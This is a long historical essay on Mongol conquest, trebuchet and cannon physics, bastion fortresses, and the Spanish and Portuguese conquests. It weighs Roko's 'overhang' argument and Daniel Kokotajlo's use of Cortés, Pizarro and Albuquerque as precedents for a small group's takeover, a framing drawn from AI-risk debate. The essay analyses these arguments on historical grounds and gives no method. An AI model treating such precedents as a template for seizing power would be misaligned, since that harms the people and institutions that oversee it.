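Most historians now think the Mongols were usually outnumbered. Sverdrup, in *Numbers in Mongol Warfare* (2010), argues that Mongol armies were much smaller than people generally suppose but still larger than the forces they met in battle. He doubts the usual estimate of more than 50,000 men on each side at Mohi. In 1214 the king of France and the German emperor each struggled to bring more than 2,000 horsemen and 10,000 men in total to one battlefield, and Hungary is unlikely to have fielded several times as many. This comparison is a good reason to reduce the Hungarian figure, but it is weaker evidence about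 the Mongols, because nearly every Mongol man was a mounted soldier and their armies did not face the same limits as a European king's.

Modern estimates disagree about which side had the larger army in Khwarazm. Sverdrup puts the Mongols at 75,000 or more and the defenders at about 40,000, so under the square law the Mongols would have won even with soldiers of equal quality. Another estimate, of 120,000 Mongols against 200,000 defenders, would require each Mongol to be about 2.8 times as effective as an opponent if the armies met all at once. They never did, because the Shah had spread his men among his cities. Whatever the totals, the Mongols therefore usually had more men where the fighting took place. At Bukhara, for example, between 30,000 and 50,000 Mongols faced a garrison of 2,000 to 20,000.

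### What was new in the thirteenth century

Nomadic horse archers had threatened settled states since the time of the Scythians, who dominated the western steppe in the first millennium BC. The Huns terrorised the Roman Empire in the fifth century, and the Seljuk Turks conquered Persia in the eleventh, but no steppe people before the Mongols took both China and Persia. Steppe peoples had long had the bow and the horse, so something else must explain why the largest conquests came in the thirteenth century.

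Unification, the most obvious explanation for the Mongol conquests, was probably necessary but certainly not enough. The steppe tribes had used much of their strength fighting one another, and Chinggis Khan turned them into a single army, at first of 98 units that each owed him a thousand men. Dividing plunder equally, with officials to check the shares, gave the men a reason to stay. But the Turks had also united most of the steppe, in the sixth century, and they did not conquer China.

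Discipline explains more of the difference between the Mongols and other mounted archers. A feigned retreat can easily become a real one, and an army that marches in separate columns needs commanders who keep to the timetable. Szabo's evidence from Mohi also points to discipline. The Mongols could teach discipline, unlike a general's personal flair. They trained officers in the khan's bodyguard of 10,000, and their armies kept winning for decades after Chinggis died in 1227.

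The Mongols acquired most of their foreign engineers through conquest, so these engineers do not explain the first victories. They later enabled the Mongols to keep conquering when they reached large walled cities, where many nomadic raids had stopped. Each conquered state supplied specialists for the next war, and Muslim engineers helped take the Chinese city of Xiangyang in 1273.

Climate may also have helped. Pederson, Hessl and colleagues (2014), in *Pluvials, droughts, the Mongol Empire, and modern Mongolia*, measured the rings of 107 living and dead Siberian pines on an old lava flow in central Mongolia. The trees grow on almost no soil and are very sensitive to drought, so wide rings indicate wet summers. The researchers compared the rings with modern weather records to estimate moisture over 1,112 years. Their reconstruction accounts for 56 percent of the variation in the modern moisture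 record. They found severe drought from 1180 to 1190, when the tribes were at war with one another, and then fifteen consecutive years of above-average moisture from 1211 to 1225, the longest such run in the record. The extra rain grew more grass, which could feed more horses.

The timing supports only part of this explanation. Chinggis had united the tribes by 1206, five years before the wet period began, and a drought began in 1226, long before the invasion of Hungary. The rain was unusually steady but not unusually heavy. Average moisture in those fifteen years was only about three-quarters of a standard deviation above the long-term mean, and some single years were wetter. Pederson and colleagues have no count of Mongol horses. *Modeling environmental variability and network formation among pastoral nomadic households* supports another possible link. In its computer model, good pasture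 made large, stable networks of herding families more likely. Hessl told Scientific American, in *Rise of Genghis Khan Linked to Unusual Rains in Mongolia*, that climate was certainly not the only influence on events.

Drought may have helped the Mongols too. In *Drought facilitated the westward expansion of the Mongol Empire in the 1230s*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used tree rings from European Russia and found that 1230 to 1238 was one of the driest periods there in 1,077 years. They argue that failed harvests weakened the Rus' principalities and that dry, hard ground was easier for cavalry. Rain in Mongolia and drought in Russia could both have helped, but an explanation that counts both wet and dry years as favourable is hard to test on a single empire. Yue and colleagues also describe continuous dry conditions in Mongolia from 1218, although the record from central Mongolia shows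 steady moisture until 1225.

The Mongols' enemies were also divided. Western Xia, the Jin and the Song dynasty ruled different parts of China. In Khwarazm, Muhammad shared power uneasily with his mother, and his own army had sacked Bukhara in 1212, so he could not count on its people's loyalty. In Hungary, the Cumans, steppe refugees who had fought the Mongols before, had joined Béla. They left after a mob killed their leader, while Béla's army was still gathering at Pest a few weeks before the battle of Mohi. Szabo cautions that Hungary's earlier internal disputes had not seriously weakened its army. Division probably made the conquests faster, but it was common in the medieval world, and an ordinary steppe army would have met many of the same divisions.

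The best-supported explanation for the Mongol conquests is that unification and discipline made an army using the old methods of mounted archery much stronger, and that captured specialists and divided opponents let it keep conquering. Good pasture probably made a large army easier to maintain. Historians cannot measure how much each factor contributed, because there was only one Mongol Empire and most of the factors appeared together.

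### Where the Mongols failed

In 1260 the Mamluks, the soldiers who ruled Egypt, defeated a Mongol army at Ain Jalut in Palestine. They faced only part of the Mongol force, because most of it had already left Syria. May describes how the Mongol conquest of the western steppe flooded the slave markets of the Middle East with Kipchak Turks, whom Egypt bought as soldiers. Steppe skills therefore spread to the Mongols' opponents because the Mongols had captured and sold the people who had them.

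Khubilai, a grandson of Chinggis who ruled China, sent fleets with largely Chinese and Korean crews against Japan in 1274 and 1281. Storms and stiff resistance defeated both. His ships were troop carriers, and the plan depended on landing cavalry safely. The Mongols also invaded Vietnam in 1258, 1285 and 1287–88 but could not establish lasting rule. World History Encyclopedia lists jungle, heavy rain, disease, war elephants and guerrilla attacks as the difficulties of their campaigns in Southeast Asia. An army that depended on open grassland for its speed and food lost much of its advantage in such terrain.

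The Mongols won a sudden victory in Hungary but failed to turn it into control. They left in 1242, about a year after they arrived, and no one knows for certain why. The great khan Ögedei had died in December 1241, which gave the princes a reason to return. Büntgen and Di Cosmo (2016), in *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary in 1242*, proposed that a wet spring had turned the plains to marsh, slowing the cavalry and ruining pasture. Pinke, Ferenczi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate of doubt*, replied that Mongol herds could have lived there, and cited a letter in which Béla told the pope that the invaders were able to settle. In *Reply to 'Climate of doubt'*, Büntgen and Di Cosmo objected that Béla wrote the letter around 1250 for political purposes and did not describe the spring of 1242. Their criticism of the letter is fair, but it does not prove that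 marshes drove the Mongols out. Laszlovszky, Romhányi and colleagues, in *Contextualizing the Mongol Invasion of Hungary in 1241–42*, still treat the reasons for the withdrawal as an open question.

The Golden Horde, the western part of the divided Mongol empire, invaded Hungary again in the winter of 1285–86 but withdrew after two months with heavy losses. Szabo mentions one weakness the Hungarians used against the invaders. Steppe horsemen moved fast on the way in, but on the way home they had to guard prisoners and stolen animals, which made them much easier to catch.

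### The overhang argument

A blogger who writes as Roko uses the Mongols to explain why some technological changes are violent and sudden instead of gradual. He describes medieval Eurasia as an overhang, a large stock of exposed people, land or resources that a new capability can seize quickly once it appears. Farmers, livestock and farmland had built up for centuries across a vast plain with little protection against a large mounted army. The arrangement looked stable only because nobody had yet assembled such an army. The argument rests on three premises.

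First, the new capability works only above a threshold size. One man with stirrups and a bow poses little military threat, but ten thousand form a small horde that can grow. Roko compares this to a forest fire, which anyone can put out when only one leaf is burning.

The second premise is that each conquest makes the next one easier. Suppose an army of 10,000 loses a fifth of its men in every conquest but recruits three-tenths of its strength from the defeated. It grows by 10 percent each time and has about 26,000 men after ten conquests. If it instead loses three-tenths and recruits a fifth, it shrinks to about 3,500. A small horde is more likely to shrink, because one bad battle can destroy it. This could create a threshold size above which hordes tend to grow. The history supports this premise well. Allied and conquered troops outnumbered the Mongols' own in the campaigns in China and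 Persia, and the Mongols got their engineers from earlier conquests.

The third premise is that the capability needs a minimum set of ingredients, and a group that lacks any of them gains little from the rest. Roko lists stirrups and composite bows alongside what he calls social technology, which includes mobile warfare, a desire for conquest and a willingness to absorb other peoples. Rivals cannot copy such a complicated combination quickly, so the first group to complete it can overrun the others before they adjust. He accepts that a slightly better weapon may spread from state to state without upsetting the balance between them.

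One reader disputed this account of the Mongols. The reader argued that horse archers had attacked their neighbours for centuries with mixed success, and that the Jin and Khwarazmian empires were hardly the "small duchies" Roko described. The reader thought the Mongols happened to have a few exceptionally good leaders in the 1200s and lost their advantage when those leaders died. Roko answered that leadership might have been one of the last missing ingredients. He argued that nothing happens when only most of the ingredients are in place, and that change is rapid once the last ones arrive. He did not insist on this, because specialists still disagree about which ingredients mattered.

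The objection that the Mongols won because of their leaders is partly right. Chinggis Khan and Subutai were exceptional, and no one can show that lesser commanders would have won. But Mongol armies defeated the Song dynasty more than fifty years after Chinggis died and three decades after Subutai did, which suggests that the army's organisation could work without them. The point about the size of the defeated empires is stronger. The Jin and the Khwarazmians had large armies and fortified cities, and the war against the Jin took more than twenty years, so the Mongols do not seem to have spread quickly through weak states.

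Roko's reply preserves the argument but makes it untestable unless someone names the ingredients before the outcome is known. If anything that was present in 1206 and absent earlier can count as the missing ingredient, the theory fits every possible history, because any conquest can be attributed to a complete set of ingredients and any failure to a missing one.

Another reader asked whether this means that nobody can measure an overhang in advance. Roko thought that people sometimes can, giving the example of a room where petrol slowly covers the floor while children play with matches. He conceded that an outside observer probably could not have picked out the young Chinggis Khan as a future conqueror, but said the observer could have seen that empires tend to conquer weaker neighbours. A third reader agreed that the union of the Mongol tribes depended on chance, but thought the danger from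 the steppe should have been obvious because the Huns and Turks had already shown it.

Earlier steppe conquests gave an observer in 1200 some basis for predicting another, but a weak one. If steppe peoples had made a very large conquest about once every 400 years, the observer could have put the chance of another in the next twenty years at about 5 percent (20 ÷ 400). The observer could not have worked out from this which tribe to watch or how far it would go. The estimate would also have rested on only a handful of steppe empires, most of which had stopped well short of what the Mongols did.

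The observer could have made a better forecast a few years later. By then one ruler commanded nearly a hundred units of a thousand riders each, and he had broken the power of the clan leaders who might have split them up again. Under the threshold premise, this would have been a warning sign, but so would the sixth-century Turks, and China survived them.

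## Siege engines, cannon and the walls that answered them

City walls were the best defence against the Mongols. Cavalry could not break through stone, feigned retreats did not draw the defenders out, and archers on the ground could aim at little more than helmets between the battlements. Attackers on ladders reached the top only a few at a time, so a small garrison did not have to fight a huge army all at once. By the usual figures, 8,000 soldiers at Xiangyang, a Chinese city on the Han River, held out against 100,000 for more than four years. Under Lanchester's square law, each defender would have had to be about 156 times as effective as each attacker to hold off the same army in open country.

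An attacker who could not storm a city could starve it, tunnel under its walls or persuade someone to open a gate. These methods took time, during which the besiegers had to find food, avoid disease and watch for a relief army. In 1259 the great khan Möngke brought more than 100,000 men against the hilltop fortress of Diaoyu in western China, which had at most 30,000 defenders. Möngke died there after about six months, and his army withdrew.

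### From ropes to counterweights

A trebuchet throws stones with a long beam that pivots on an axle near one end. A sling at the tip of the long arm holds the stone. In the older version, which Chinese armies had by about the fourth century BC, a crew pulled ropes tied to the short arm. Fulton (2016), in *Artillery in and around the Latin East (1097-1291)*, cites an estimate that these Chinese machines threw stones of 1 to 60 kilograms about 75 to 120 metres. The newer version, which appeared around the Mediterranean in the twelfth century, used a heavy counterweight instead of a pulling crew, often a wooden box full of stones or earth.

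A crew pulling ropes can use only the energy of a single heave, and only so many people fit around the machine. With a counterweight, the crew can spend several minutes raising a heavy box and then release that work at once. Suppose 40 men each pull with a force of 400 newtons, roughly the weight of 40 kilograms, over 1.5 metres. Together they supply 24,000 joules. A 6,000-kilogram box falling 3 metres releases about 177,000 joules, more than seven times as much. The box also pulls equally hard on every shot, while a crew pulls less hard as it tires.

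The range follows from the energy. Let M be the mass of the counterweight, h the height it falls, m the mass of the stone, v the stone's speed on leaving the sling, and ε the efficiency, meaning the share of the energy that reaches the stone. With g for the acceleration due to gravity:

½mv² = εMgh

A stone thrown at 45 degrees over level ground, with no air resistance, travels a distance R = v²/g. Combining the two equations removes g:

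R = 2εMh/m

A trebuchet with a 6,000-kilogram counterweight that drops 3 metres, working at 40 percent efficiency, throws a 100-kilogram stone 2 × 0.4 × 6,000 × 3 ÷ 100 = 144 metres. Doubling the counterweight's mass doubles the range, and doubling the stone's mass halves it.

Working replicas suggest that 40 percent of the ideal range is a reasonable assumption. *Experimental Reconstruction of a Medieval Trébuchet* (Hansen, 1992) describes a full-size Danish machine whose base follows a thirteenth-century plan. With a 2,000-kilogram counterweight, it threw a 15-kilogram cement ball 168 metres. Saimre (2006), in *Trebuchet*, measured the counterweight's drop from Hansen's drawings and found that the machine reached 34 percent of its ideal range. He puts most machines between 10 and 70 percent. A replica that Napoleon III ordered in the nineteenth century had more than twice the Danish machine's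 counterweight but threw a lighter ball only 7 metres further. Its short arm was 30 centimetres long, so the counterweight fell only about half a metre.

Horsdal (2025), in *The swinging counterweight trebuchet. On internal friction*, calculated a much longer range for a large engine, 286 metres with a 96-kilogram stone. The calculation scales up a small machine fitted with motion sensors, which Horsdal, Johansen and Rasmussen (2025), in *The swinging counterweight trebuchet. Experiments on inner movement and ranges*, found to be about 70 percent efficient. Horsdal's efficiency figure for the large engine is 73 percent, but it leaves out air resistance after the stone leaves the sling and the energy needed to lift the beam, which is nearly a fifth of what the counterweight releases. The engine reaches about half the ideal range given by the simple formula.

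| Machine | Counterweight (kg) | Drop (m) | Stone (kg) | Range (m) | Share of ideal range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6,000 | 3.0 | 100 | 144 | 40% |
| Danish replica | 2,000 | 1.84 | 15 | 168 | 34% |
| Estonian replica at Varbola | 1,400 | 1.96 | 10 | 120 | 22% |
| Horsdal's calculated engine | 7,232 | 3.8 | 96 | 286 | 50% |

Builders have also fallen short of their own forecasts. As work began on a 22-ton trebuchet at Warwick Castle in England, Archaeology Magazine's *Reconstructing Medieval Artillery* (2005) gave its expected range as up to 300 metres. *Full-scale trebuchet*, by Carpenter Oak, the firm that built it, reports about 200 metres with an 18-kilogram projectile.

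The machines were accurate once the crew had adjusted them. Hansen's team of ten to twelve people could fire every ten minutes and hit the same stretch of wall repeatedly, with shots straying only two or three metres to either side. But the adjustment took skill, because the crew had to match the length of the sling and the curve of the hook that released it to the weight of the stone. In 1206 Russian besiegers at Holm, in what is now Latvia, copied a German stone-thrower and hurled the stones backwards into their own men.

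Whether trebuchets could knock down a strong castle wall is less certain. Smithsonian Magazine's *Ready…Aim…Fire!* describes a television project in Scotland in which more than fifty craftsmen built replicas to find out, and credits the original engines with bringing down castle walls. Fulton compared written accounts with surviving fortifications in the crusader states and concluded that even the largest trebuchets there were "not effective breaching engines" as late as 1291. His evidence is more relevant to real sieges because it comes from the walls the engines faced. Trebuchets could still smash battlements, roofs and wooden forts, and drive defenders from the top of a wall.

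Siege engines also frightened people. During Edward I's wars in Wales in the late thirteenth century, 60 oxen hauled one engine to the castle of Emlyn, and 120 packhorses carried 480 stones for it. The operation cost a little over £18, and the garrison seems to have surrendered without a fight.

### Xiangyang and Fancheng

Xiangyang and its twin city Fancheng faced each other across the Han River, which flows into the Yangtze. They guarded the way into southern China, which the Song dynasty still ruled. A Mongol assault had failed there in 1257. Ten years later Khubilai ordered another attempt under Aju, a Mongol general, and Liu Zheng, a Song commander who had defected.

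Aju and Liu Zheng began the blockade in 1268 with a ring of forts. They then built about 5,000 vessels and trained 70,000 men to fight on the water, to stop the Song from supplying the cities by boat. Song relief forces lost 1,000 men in October 1270, 2,000 in August 1271 and most of a force of 3,000 the next month. In 1272 about 3,000 men in a hundred paddle boats fought their way into Xiangyang with supplies but could not get out, and the Song sent no more relief.

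The Mongols had about a hundred crew-pulled trebuchets with a range of roughly 100 metres. The defenders widened the moat to about 150 metres, which put the walls out of range of most of these machines, and hung thick netting over the walls to soften hits. Khubilai therefore asked his nephew Abaqa for experts. Abaqa ruled the Ilkhanate, the Mongol state in Persia and Iraq, where engineers knew the counterweight trebuchet. He sent two engineers, Ismail and Ala al-Din, who built about twenty engines at the siege.

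According to some modern accounts, these engines threw stones weighing over 300 kilograms a distance of 500 metres. At 40 percent efficiency and with a 4-metre drop, that would have required a counterweight of about 47 tonnes, which is hard to believe. A biography of Ismail gives the stone's weight as 150 catties, or roughly 90 kilograms. The six-tonne engine in the worked example would throw such a stone 160 metres, just far enough to cross the moat. The new engines could therefore have been decisive with far less power than those modern accounts suggest.

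The Mongols attacked Fancheng first, early in 1273. They destroyed the floating bridge to Xiangyang, so neither garrison could help the other. Under cover of the bombardment they filled in the moat and stormed the walls, with heavy losses on both sides. Fancheng, which had held out for years, fell within days. The engineers then moved their engines against Xiangyang, where the stones wrecked towers on the wall and sank deep into the ground. Its commander, Lü Wenhuan, surrendered on 14 March 1273 in return for a post as governor under the Mongols.

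The blockade probably did more than the engines to take Xiangyang. Without the Mongol fleet and forts, the Song could have replaced dead soldiers and sent food indefinitely. The garrison was already short of supplies in 1271, and after 1272 it had little hope of relief, so hunger might well have forced a surrender eventually. The new engines made the assault on Fancheng much easier, and the city's fall showed Lü what would happen if he refused to surrender. The engines may have saved the Mongols months or even years, but nobody can say how long the cities would have held out without them. Quarrels on the Song side mattered too. The general in charge of relieving the cities was an enemy of the Lü family, and the court let the Lüs ignore his orders.

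The surrender opened the Han River and then the Yangtze to the Mongols. Lü also persuaded relatives who commanded other fortresses to change sides, an advantage that siege engines could not have provided. The Song capital fell in 1276, and the last resistance ended in 1279. The Song had begun building their own improved counterweight trebuchets as early as 1273, but by then they had lost their strongest position.

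### Cannon against high walls

Trebuchets and cannon were in use together for more than a century. Saimre attributes this to the trebuchet's simplicity. It needed only timber, rope and stones, and it worked in the rain, whereas early cannon needed dry powder and a constant source of fire. By the middle of the fifteenth century, gunners had stronger powder, longer barrels and, increasingly, iron balls. A 15-kilogram iron ball fired at 300 metres a second would carry 675,000 joules, nearly ten times as much as the 100-kilogram stone in the earlier example. It would also fly almost flat, so gunners could aim low on a wall and bring down everything above. Tall walls had protected towns against ladders, but their height now made them easier to hit and topple.

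Several places went through sieges both before and after this change.

| Place | Earlier siege | Later siege |
|---|---|---|
| Rouen | 1418–19, nearly six months | 1449, about three weeks |
| Cherbourg | 1418, about five months | 1450, about a month |
| Constantinople | 717–18, about a year, without success | 1453, under eight weeks |
| Monte San Giovanni, near Naples | Seven years, by reputation | 1495, about eight hours |

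These comparisons exaggerate the effect of the guns. When the English besieged Rouen in 1418, they already had cannon, though less effective ones, and they starved the city into surrender. In 1449 the citizens of Rouen rose against the English garrison and let the French in. The story that Monte San Giovanni once held out for seven years may be a legend.

The French campaigns of 1449 to 1453 drove the English out of all of France except Calais. Jean Bureau, who ran the royal artillery with his brother Gaspard, could move heavy guns from one town to the next and have them firing quickly. At Cherbourg his men set up some guns on the beach and covered them with greased hides when the tide came in. Normandy fell in a year. Many garrisons surrendered as soon as the guns arrived, knowing that a breach would let the attackers storm and sack the town. But the English garrisons were also small and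 badly paid, and no large army came to relieve them after the French won at Formigny in April 1450. France also had a new standing army, so the guns were only part of a much stronger force.

In 1451 the French took Gascony, in the south-west, but the people of Bordeaux invited the English back the next year. At Castillon in July 1453 the English commander, John Talbot, attacked a French camp where Bureau had placed his guns behind a ditch and an earth bank. The guns helped destroy Talbot's army, and Bordeaux surrendered in October. Talbot's defeat showed that artillery could also make a prepared position much harder to attack.

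At Constantinople in 1453, the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II had perhaps 80,000 men against about 7,000 defenders. His largest gun fired stone balls weighing around half a tonne, but only about seven times a day. Its maker, a Hungarian called Orban, had first offered to work for the Byzantine emperor, who could not afford him. The guns broke open walls that had kept out land attacks for a thousand years. Every night the defenders filled the gaps with earth and timber, which absorbed cannonballs better than masonry did, and for weeks they beat back every assault.

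Constantinople fell to a mass attack on 29 May 1453. By then Mehmed II had dragged ships overland into the harbour, forcing the defenders to spread out further. They had about 20 kilometres of walls to guard, or one man for roughly every three metres if nobody rested. The guns were probably needed to breach the land walls, but a larger garrison might have held the breach. Crusaders had taken the city in 1204, before Europe had cannon.

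Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in September 1494 with about 25,000 men and bronze guns on wheeled carriages, which horses could pull as fast as the army marched. He entered Naples the following February. His gunners breached the few fortresses that resisted, and his troops massacred some of the defenders, which discouraged others from resisting. Most of the journey involved little fighting, however, because Milan was his ally, Florence's ruler handed over several strongholds, and the king of Naples abdicated before Charles arrived. An alliance of Italian and foreign powers forced Charles to leave in 1495, and by the end of 1496 his garrisons in the kingdom had lost nearly everything he had won.

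### The bastion fortress

Italian cities first used earthworks to defend against cannon. When French and Florentine troops attacked Pisa in 1500, their guns knocked down a long stretch of the old wall, but the attackers found a new ditch and earth rampart behind it, and the assault failed. Earthworks also helped Padua hold out against a much larger army in 1509. These defences were cheap and quick to build, but rain wore them away. Over the next decades engineers developed a permanent version, the bastion fortress.

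The builders made the walls low and very thick, with masonry in front and packed earth behind, and set them in a wide ditch. The ditch protected against ladders, as the height of older walls had. The ground beyond it sloped gently up towards the fortress and hid most of the wall from distant guns. Cannonballs that hit the wall usually buried themselves in the earth.

Low walls are easier to climb once attackers cross the ditch, so defenders must be able to shoot along every part of them. A round or square tower leaves a blind spot directly in front of it that nobody on the neighbouring walls can hit, and attackers can shelter there while they dig. Engineers removed this blind spot by replacing the tower with a bastion, a low platform shaped like an arrowhead. Its two front faces follow the lines of fire from the bastions on either side. Guns in its short sides, where the bastion joins the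 main wall, fire along that wall and across the face of the next bastion, so anyone who reaches the ditch comes under fire from the side. Neighbouring bastions had to be close enough to cover each other, usually a few hundred metres apart.

The defenders' guns also forced besiegers to keep their distance. To surround a round town with a radius of 500 metres, an army that stayed 200 metres away to avoid arrows would need a line 4.4 kilometres long. If cannon kept the army 1,000 metres away, the line would grow to 9.4 kilometres and need more than twice as many men. To get closer, soldiers had to dig zigzag trenches, move their guns forward and repeat the process until they could fire at the wall from the edge of the ditch.

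The new fortresses were extremely expensive. In the 1540s Antwerp spent about a million florins on a circuit with nine bastions. Rome planned eighteen bastions but abandoned most of them after one cost 44,000 ducats. The republic of Siena spent so much on new fortifications that it could not afford enough soldiers to defend them, and it lost its independence in 1555 after a siege of about fifteen months. Historians still argue over whether such costs favoured larger states.

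By the 1530s engineers were building bastions in much of Italy, and Trapani in Sicily had begun rebuilding its sea walls in the new style. The design reached the Netherlands and the Mediterranean islands by the middle of the century. Sieges became long again. Famagusta in Cyprus, where Venice had modernised the medieval walls, held out for eleven months against a far larger Ottoman army before surrendering in August 1571. Ostend, in what is now Belgium, resisted a Spanish army from 1601 to 1604, partly because Dutch ships kept bringing men and food. As at Xiangyang, how long a garrison could hold out depended on whether supplies could get through as well as on its walls.

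The attackers' advantage lasted about eighty years, from the 1420s, when cannon began to take cities regularly, to the successful defence of Pisa in 1500. It lasted about 110 years if counted to the 1530s, when permanent bastions became common. In Italy it was much shorter, because the French did not bring their new guns there until 1494. Pisa improvised a successful defence within six years, and many Italian cities had permanent bastions within about forty. Where nobody rebuilt the walls, the advantage lasted much longer. In some sieges of the English Civil War in the 1640s, cannon were still battering medieval castles.

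The bastion fortress spread too late to help the English in Normandy and Gascony or the Byzantines. By then, France and the Ottoman Empire had held their conquests for more than half a century and could use the new fortifications to defend them.

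## Small expeditions against large states

While Italian engineers were replacing high walls with bastions, Spanish and Portuguese expeditions overseas were attacking states many times their size. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca highlands with 168, and Afonso de Albuquerque usually attacked Indian Ocean ports with around a thousand Portuguese. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the three campaigns to argue that a small group with a modest edge can sometimes seize a large part of the world. These troop counts, however, leave out most of the people who fought on the European side.

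### Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521

The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities that collected tribute from several million people in central Mexico. The strongest, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519 with his 500 men, about 15 horses and a few cannon. He was defying the governor of Cuba, and he disabled his ships so his men could not turn back.

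In September Cortés reached Tlaxcala, an independent state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs and their Otomi neighbours fought him before they joined him. *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021) compares two native records of the first meeting. A Tlaxcaltec history prepared for the king of Spain shows local people giving the newcomers turkeys, while an Otomi map shows bearded horsemen cutting off heads. The Tlaxcaltecs had reason to leave out the fighting because they were claiming privileges from Spain as loyal allies. After joining Cortés, they supplied food, a safe place to retreat and tens of thousands of warriors.

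The emperor Moctezuma let Cortés into Tenochtitlan in November, and Cortés soon took him prisoner and tried to rule through him. In the spring of 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed with orders to arrest Cortés and a Spanish force about twice as large as Cortés's own. Cortés captured him in a surprise attack and enlisted most of his men. Meanwhile the Spaniards in the capital massacred worshippers at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died in the fighting, and Spanish and native accounts disagree about who killed him. Cortés lost several hundred Spaniards and many more Tlaxcaltecs as he fought his way out at night. If Tlaxcala had turned the survivors away, the expedition would probably have ended there.

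Cortés came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 small warships and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The siege of Tenochtitlan began in May. At the end of June the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, roughly a tenth of those present, and sacrificed them on the main temple. Tens of thousands of Cortés's allies then went home. They returned in July, when the defenders had fallen back to the last district of the island, and the city surrendered on 13 August.

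### Pizarro in Peru, 1532–1572

The Inca Empire was larger. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) puts its population at 8 to 10 million, spread from southern Colombia to northern Chile and ruled by only about 100,000 ethnic Incas. In the 1520s an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and two of his other sons fought a civil war for the throne. One of them, Atahualpa, had just won when Pizarro reached the town of Cajamarca in November 1532 with 168 men and 60 to 70 horses.

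According to TIME's *Guns, Germs and Steel* (2011), Atahualpa's men outnumbered Pizarro's by 476 to one, which implies an army of about 80,000. Under Lanchester's square law, each Spaniard would have had to be about 227,000 (476²) times as effective as an opponent to beat such an army in open battle. Pizarro instead invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town square and hid his men in the surrounding buildings. Most of the Inca army stayed in camp outside the town, and Atahualpa came with several thousand attendants who carried few weapons. The Spaniards seized him and killed between 2,000 and 7,000 people without losing a man. Adam Herring, an Inca specialist at Southern Methodist University, thinks the Incas were overconfident because they did not understand how violent an attack with horses and metal weapons could be.

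Atahualpa kept giving orders from captivity for eight months, and his generals held back for fear that the Spaniards would kill him. His subjects paid a ransom in gold and silver equal to half a century of European production, according to Macmillan's history textbook. Pizarro executed him anyway. With help from Atahualpa's enemies, the Spaniards entered the capital, Cuzco, in November 1533 and installed another of Huayna Capac's sons, Manco Inca, as a puppet ruler.

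Manco escaped in 1536 and raised a revolt. Tens of thousands of his warriors surrounded fewer than 200 Spaniards and their native allies in Cuzco. Pizarro sent relief columns up from the coast, and the Incas trapped and destroyed four of them in the mountains, killing about as many Spaniards as had fought at Cajamarca. The Incas also adapted to Spanish weapons. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024), a review of eight recent books, notes Alan Covey's evidence that Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. But Manco could not retake Cuzco, and another Inca army failed on the flat ground around Lima. As his followers drifted away, he withdrew to the forested region of Vilcabamba. An independent Inca state survived there until the Spaniards finished the conquest in 1572, forty years after Pizarro captured the emperor in an afternoon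 at Cajamarca.

### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, to 1515

The Portuguese first sailed around Africa to India in 1498. They were too few to conquer the large Asian states, so they set out to control trade by holding a handful of ports. Their main asset was the heavily armed sailing ship. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) quotes royal instructions of 1500 that told captains to use their artillery and avoid fighting at close quarters. In 1502, 18 Portuguese ships met about 90 Indian vessels off the Malabar coast of south-west India. They sailed through in a line, fired, reloaded with ready-measured bags of powder and turned to repeat the attack. The Indian ships had many guns, but these were too small to damage Portuguese hulls.

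This advantage had limits. At Chaul in March 1508 a fleet from Egypt and the Indian state of Gujarat defeated the Portuguese, who were short of gunpowder, and sank their commander's ship. The Portuguese won at Diu the next year, partly because the Egyptians' Gujarati allies deserted them.

Albuquerque, who became governor in 1509, took Goa for good in November 1510, although its defenders had artillery too. In 1511 he attacked Melaka, a trading city on the Malay Peninsula with perhaps 100,000 people. A naval bombardment failed, so 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian allies landed and stormed the wooden stockade. The Portuguese built a timber fort within a month, then a stone one, and held the city for 130 years.

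Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's progress in writing that he had completed his plan to control the region's strategic ports by 1513. Albuquerque's assault on Aden, which guards the way into the Red Sea, failed that year, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515, the year he died. Muslim merchants from southern India kept trading with the Red Sea in defiance of the Portuguese.

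### Steel, horses, guns and ships

The same four kinds of equipment had quite different effects in the three campaigns.

| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Swords cut cotton armour; metal armour stopped many obsidian blades | Similar advantage over clubs and bronze | Small advantage, since opponents had steel |
| Horses | Broke up infantry in open country, less useful in the city | Caused panic at Cajamarca; dominated flat ground but not gorges | Almost no part |
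| Guns | Few and slow; useful against barricades and canoes | About a dozen handguns and a few small cannon, mainly for shock | Heavy ship's guns sank vessels at a distance |
| Ships | Brought men and horses; blockaded the island city | Brought reinforcements from Panama | The main advantage |

Guns are the easiest of the Spaniards' advantages to overrate. If the dozen handgunners at Cajamarca had each fired once every two minutes for two hours and never missed, they would have hit 720 people (12 × 60), far fewer than died. Swords, lances and the crush of the crowd must have killed most of the rest. In a 1991 essay on the fall of the Incas, the historian John Guilmartin likewise emphasised steel and horses over firearms. The military historian Bret Devereaux thinks a Roman or Han Chinese army from fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed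 the ocean.

TheCollector's *The Inca Empire* rates Inca weapons as almost entirely ineffective against Spanish steel armour, but a stone to the head killed Pizarro's half-brother Juan during the siege of Cuzco. Horses probably mattered more than armour, because people in the Americas had never had to stop a cavalry charge. But a rider in a narrow valley could not charge uphill at men rolling boulders, as the Spanish relief columns found in 1536.

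Cortés disabled the fleet that brought him to Mexico, but ships remained important to his campaign. Later ships from the Caribbean brought reinforcements that replaced many of his losses. Thirteen warships on the lake around Tenochtitlan then kept food and water from reaching the city. Spanish shipwrights designed these warships but depended on thousands of native porters from Tlaxcala to carry the timbers over the mountains.

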